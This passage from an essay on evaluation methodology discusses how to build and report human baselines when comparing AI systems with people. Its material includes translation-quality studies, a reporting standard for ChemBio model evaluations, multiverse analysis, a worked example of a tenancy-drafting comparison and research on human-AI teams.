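The planted errors have to resemble real ones. The scrambled text that Läubli and colleagues used can show whether a rater is paying attention, but not whether they would notice a wrong name. Kim and colleagues built a test set called REBEAL by planting seven kinds of error in reference translations. They then checked whether automatic metrics wrongly scored a translation higher against the damaged reference than against the original. The most robust metric made this mistake in 7% of cases on average, but in 23% when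 the planted error was a wrong name. Reporting only the average would have hidden most of that weakness. Native speakers preferred the undamaged version in 99.8% of comparisons, though the task was easy because the two versions differed only in the planted error.

Agreement is a weaker criterion than error detection, because raters can agree by missing the same errors. It can also favour the wrong design. At WMT in 2019, crowd workers repeated their own scores more consistently on isolated sentences than on whole articles, although people rarely read news as isolated sentences. When the criteria conflict, match to the intended use should usually come first, because consistent scores don't support the claim if they measure something else.

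### How does the translation critics' advice hold up?

The table applies these criteria to the five recommendations that Läubli and colleagues made.

| Recommendation | Reason that doesn't depend on who wins | Weak point | Has WMT adopted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use professional translators as raters | They find more errors and agree more often | Other professionals wrote the answer key | For 6 of 15 language directions in 2025 |
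| Judge documents, not sentences | People read documents, and some errors are invisible in one sentence | Fewer and less consistent ratings for the same money | Partly: raters score segments within a document |
| Judge fluency as well as adequacy | Readers need both | Someone must decide how much each counts | Not as a separate score in its main method |
| Don't heavily edit the human translation for fluency | Editing can remove meaning | One edited translation, from a different vendor | No clear equivalent |
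| Use texts first written in the source language | People rarely need a text translated back | Original texts can still be too easy | Yes, since 2019 |

The advice to test on original texts has the best support. It follows from the purpose of translation, and machines gained an advantage from translated text in many languages. Showing raters the document has almost as much support, though how much context they need is less certain.

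The evidence for using professional raters is good but partly circular. In the English-to-Russian study, professionals found more of the listed errors than bilingual non-professionals did, but professionals had also compiled the list. Researchers could avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves. The evidence that professionals agree with each other more than non-professionals do comes from only five people.

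The recommendation against heavy editing is the weakest of the five, because following it may make the human translation less like real professional work. Läubli and colleagues also acknowledge that all their experiments were limited to a few raters, one kind of text and one language direction.

Human translations are now often rated below machine translations. The advice on raters and documents still applies, but following it no longer predictably favors the human translator, because raters who miss most errors can hide a machine's lead as easily as a human's. Separate fluency scores may matter more than before, because an overall average can hide that a machine is more accurate but less fluent than the human translator.

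The advice on human translations now needs to cover more than editing. An organiser also has to show that the translation is good enough to represent the people the claim is about, and that its translators worked without machine help, which WMT did not require in 2026.

### What should a report say about the people?

When AI companies release a new model, they often publish a report describing how they tested it. Some of these tests check whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and the scores are hard to interpret without knowing how experts score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard for such tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

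For a human baseline, they ask the developer to publish:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them;
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty, and any difference between their test and the model's;
- how much time they had, what tools they could use and what motivated them to do well.

The developer should include these details even if another organisation tested the people. A report with no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues warn that other models are a poor substitute, because each new model can look only slightly more capable than the last while the whole group becomes dangerous.

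Many of these requirements draw on Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines* that published baselines are often inadequate. Citing that paper, McCaslin and colleagues list several recurring faults. Samples are often too small. Researchers call a model "above human average" without defining whose average they mean, and they sometimes shorten the human test to save money, which makes the scores harder to compare. The proposed remedies include choosing the number of participants with a power calculation and giving people suitable incentives, time and tools.

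A weak human baseline makes a model look more capable, which helps a company advertising a translation system but hurts one trying to show that its model can't help build a weapon. The second company benefits if the human experts do well, or if the model does badly because nobody tried hard to get its best performance. Readers therefore need equally full details about how the developer tested the people and the model.

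In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time. None met seven of the criteria. No report included an example question, a full account of how the testers prompted the model, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed its conclusion.

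The Gemini report gave no human scores for its chemical and biological tests. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. But one comparison, on a virology test, was uneven because Gemini had to pick one correct answer from a list, while the experts had to pick every correct answer. The format makes a large difference on that test, where o3 scored 59% on the easier version and 44% on the harder one. o3's predecessor also scored 59% on the easier version but only 35% on the harder one, so only the harder version showed o3's improvement.

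These reports predate the standard, so they show what developers disclosed unprompted, not whether developers now comply with it. The three reviewers had helped write the standard, although they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. STREAM covers only reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion even if its test was badly designed.

The quality of such reports increasingly matters to regulators. The EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critiques of benchmarks.

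### Fixing the plan, then showing the alternatives

Preregistration means writing down the design, the rules for excluding data and the analysis before collecting any results, then publishing the plan or filing it with an independent party. Readers can then check whether the researchers changed anything after seeing the results. On one criterion, McCaslin and colleagues give full credit only to reports that state whether the developer preregistered its interpretation of the results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, also includes an analysis plan made in advance and a pilot to calibrate the baselines.

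The first experiment by Läubli and colleagues shows why rules for excluding data should be written beforehand. Dropping two raters' sentence-level judgements of adequacy turned a nearly even vote into a small lead for the machine. The team had a sound reason for dropping them, but a rule set in advance would have removed any suspicion about the choice.

A preregistered plan can still be a bad one, and it commits researchers to one set of choices when several may be reasonable. As Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, a multiverse analysis reports the result under all of them. Researchers list the decisions they could have made differently, find defensible alternatives for each, remove combinations that make no sense, and run the analysis for every remaining combination.

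Linde and colleagues applied this to a study that found news outlets cover China more when their country trades more with it. They varied six decisions, such as which words count as a mention of China, for a total of 144 combinations. The estimated effect was positive in all of them, but whether its uncertainty interval included zero depended on these decisions.

Microsoft's 2018 ratings can support a very small multiverse analysis. The table shows Combo-6's lead on the 100-point scale over two of the human-made comparators, for three choices of text. The figures come from the scores that Hassan and colleagues and Graham and colleagues reported.

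| Compared with | All sentences | First written in Chinese | First written in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human translation | +0.5 | −2.8 | +3.8 |
| Corrected Google output | +1.7 | +0.2 | +3.5 |

The machine leads in five of the six cells, but only one cell matches a claim that Combo-6 translates Chinese news as well as a professional working from scratch. In that cell the human translator leads, though not significantly. Removing unsuitable combinations can therefore decide the verdict, which is why Linde and colleagues recommend preregistering the choice of combinations.

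They also suggest limiting the analysis to the most important decisions, because each combination takes time and computing power to run. In tests that involve people, some alternatives cost far more to try than others. Reanalysing ratings with a different exclusion rule costs almost nothing, but finding out what different raters would have thought requires hiring them.

### Can a system draft a tenancy agreement as well as a solicitor?

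Suppose a company claims that its system drafts tenancy agreements as well as an English solicitor. The example is invented, including the error rates.

The company first has to specify which agreements its claim covers. It chooses tenancy agreements for private homes in England, which excludes commercial leases. It then draws 550 client files at random from the past year's work at 100 law firms, keeping unusual tenancies in the sample at their natural frequency.

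"A solicitor" means a typical one who does this work, so the company draws 55 at random from the same firms, and each drafts ten agreements. The solicitors get their usual fee and time, their standard templates and a legal database, and a colleague checks the draft if that is the firm's practice. The system works from the same files, templates and database. The solicitors and the system can both question someone who plays the client and knows the full file. The company chooses its prompts beforehand, using separate files, and submits the system's first draft each time.

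The raters are property solicitors from other firms. They read the whole agreement and the client's instructions, because a well-written clause can still contradict another clause or the instructions. A clerk puts every draft into the same layout to make its origin harder to guess. Two raters independently decide whether each draft has a serious defect, meaning one they would insist on correcting before anyone signed. A third rater settles disagreements.

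To check the raters, the researchers plant defects in 100 extra drafts, 50 written by solicitors and 50 by the system. One draft might state two different rents, and another might make the wrong party responsible for repairs. The researchers specify in the plan what share of the defects the raters must find and how far detection rates may differ between the solicitors' drafts and the system's. With so few drafts, this check would reveal only a large difference.

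Landlords' and tenants' advisers set the margin. They decide that the system may produce at most five more seriously defective drafts per 100 than the solicitors do. A pilot suggests that solicitors' drafts have a 10% defect rate. Drafts by the same solicitor tend to resemble one another, so the researchers assume a correlation of 0.05, which multiplies the variance on the human side by 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. If the system is truly as good as the solicitors, the number of files needed for an 80% chance of showing that it stays within the margin is

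n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 × 1.45 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.05² ≈ 545

The researchers round this up to 550. The formula does not account for both sides working from the same files, which should make the comparison somewhat more precise. It also assumes that the raters are equally strict with both sides.

Before anyone drafts an agreement, the researchers publish the plan and state what each result would allow them to claim. The table assumes that 10% of the solicitors' drafts will be defective.

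| Extra defective drafts by the system, per 100 | 90% interval | Claim allowed |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −8.0 to −2.0 | The system is better than typical solicitors at avoiding serious defects |
| 0 | −3.3 to 3.3 | The two are equal to within 5 defective drafts per 100 |
| +3 | −0.5 to 6.5 | No verdict |
| +4 | 0.5 to 7.5 | The system is worse, perhaps by less than the margin |
| +10 | 6.2 to 13.8 | The system is worse by more than the margin |

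The +3 row would count as parity under Microsoft's 2018 definition, but here it supports no claim. The company would need more files to settle the question.

Even the best result covers only serious defects. It doesn't show that clients find the system's agreements clearer, or that the system never makes a disastrous mistake. If none of its 550 drafts contained a mistake that could make a client lose their home, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about one in 180.

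The plan also lists three decisions that reasonable people might make differently: whether one rater's objection is enough to call a draft defective, whether to include solicitors who missed the deadline, and whether to give unusual tenancies more weight. Each decision has two options, so there are eight combinations, each with its own verdict. The company reports all eight verdicts and says which combination it chose in advance. If the system passes only when it takes two objections to call a draft defective, readers should know that the claim depends on that rule.

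Such a test is expensive. Having two raters read each of 1,200 drafts takes 1,200 hours at half an hour per reading, plus the time to settle disagreements. A company with less money could compare the system with one experienced solicitor on 50 files, but it should then claim only that the system did about as well as that solicitor, and with a much wider margin.

### Should people and machines compete at all?

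Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to the emphasis on testing AI against people. They argue that developers build systems to score well on benchmarks, so these tests encourage systems that replace workers. A system earns little credit on them for asking a useful question, admitting uncertainty or helping its user learn. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much better people do with an AI than without one.

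Solo results can be a poor guide to teamwork. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others, who found that the most accurate AI doesn't always make the best team, because its users may struggle to predict when it will be wrong. They also cite Chen and Chan's experiment on creative work, in which feedback from a language model brought non-experts closer to expert quality, but experts did worse when the model wrote the main draft. A solicitor who corrects a tenancy agreement drafted by the system might therefore produce a worse one than a solicitor who starts from scratch.

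Solo tests and tests of human–AI teams measure different things, as Kulveit and colleagues accept. They would keep solo tests for quick screening and use real human–AI teams to test systems close to release. A landlord who plans to use the system without a lawyer needs to know how well it works alone. So does a law firm deciding whether to cut jobs. If a contest is misleading, people could lose those jobs and clients could get worse work. The worry that contests steer developers towards replacing people is a good reason to build other benchmarks too, but claims of human-level performance still need testing.

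A test of how well people and AI work together should also measure how each performs alone. Kulveit and colleagues propose a study of real software problems with four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working together live, and the two taking turns. Researchers need the AI-alone condition to avoid crediting the partnership for work the AI would have done just as well by itself, and the person-alone condition to tell whether the AI helped.

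Tests of human-AI teams have their own baseline problem, because some people are much better than others at working with AI. Kulveit and colleagues say that measuring this skill is a good place to start. In the tenancy test, the company could add a third group of solicitors who correct the system's drafts. It would have to report how much practice those solicitors had with the system.
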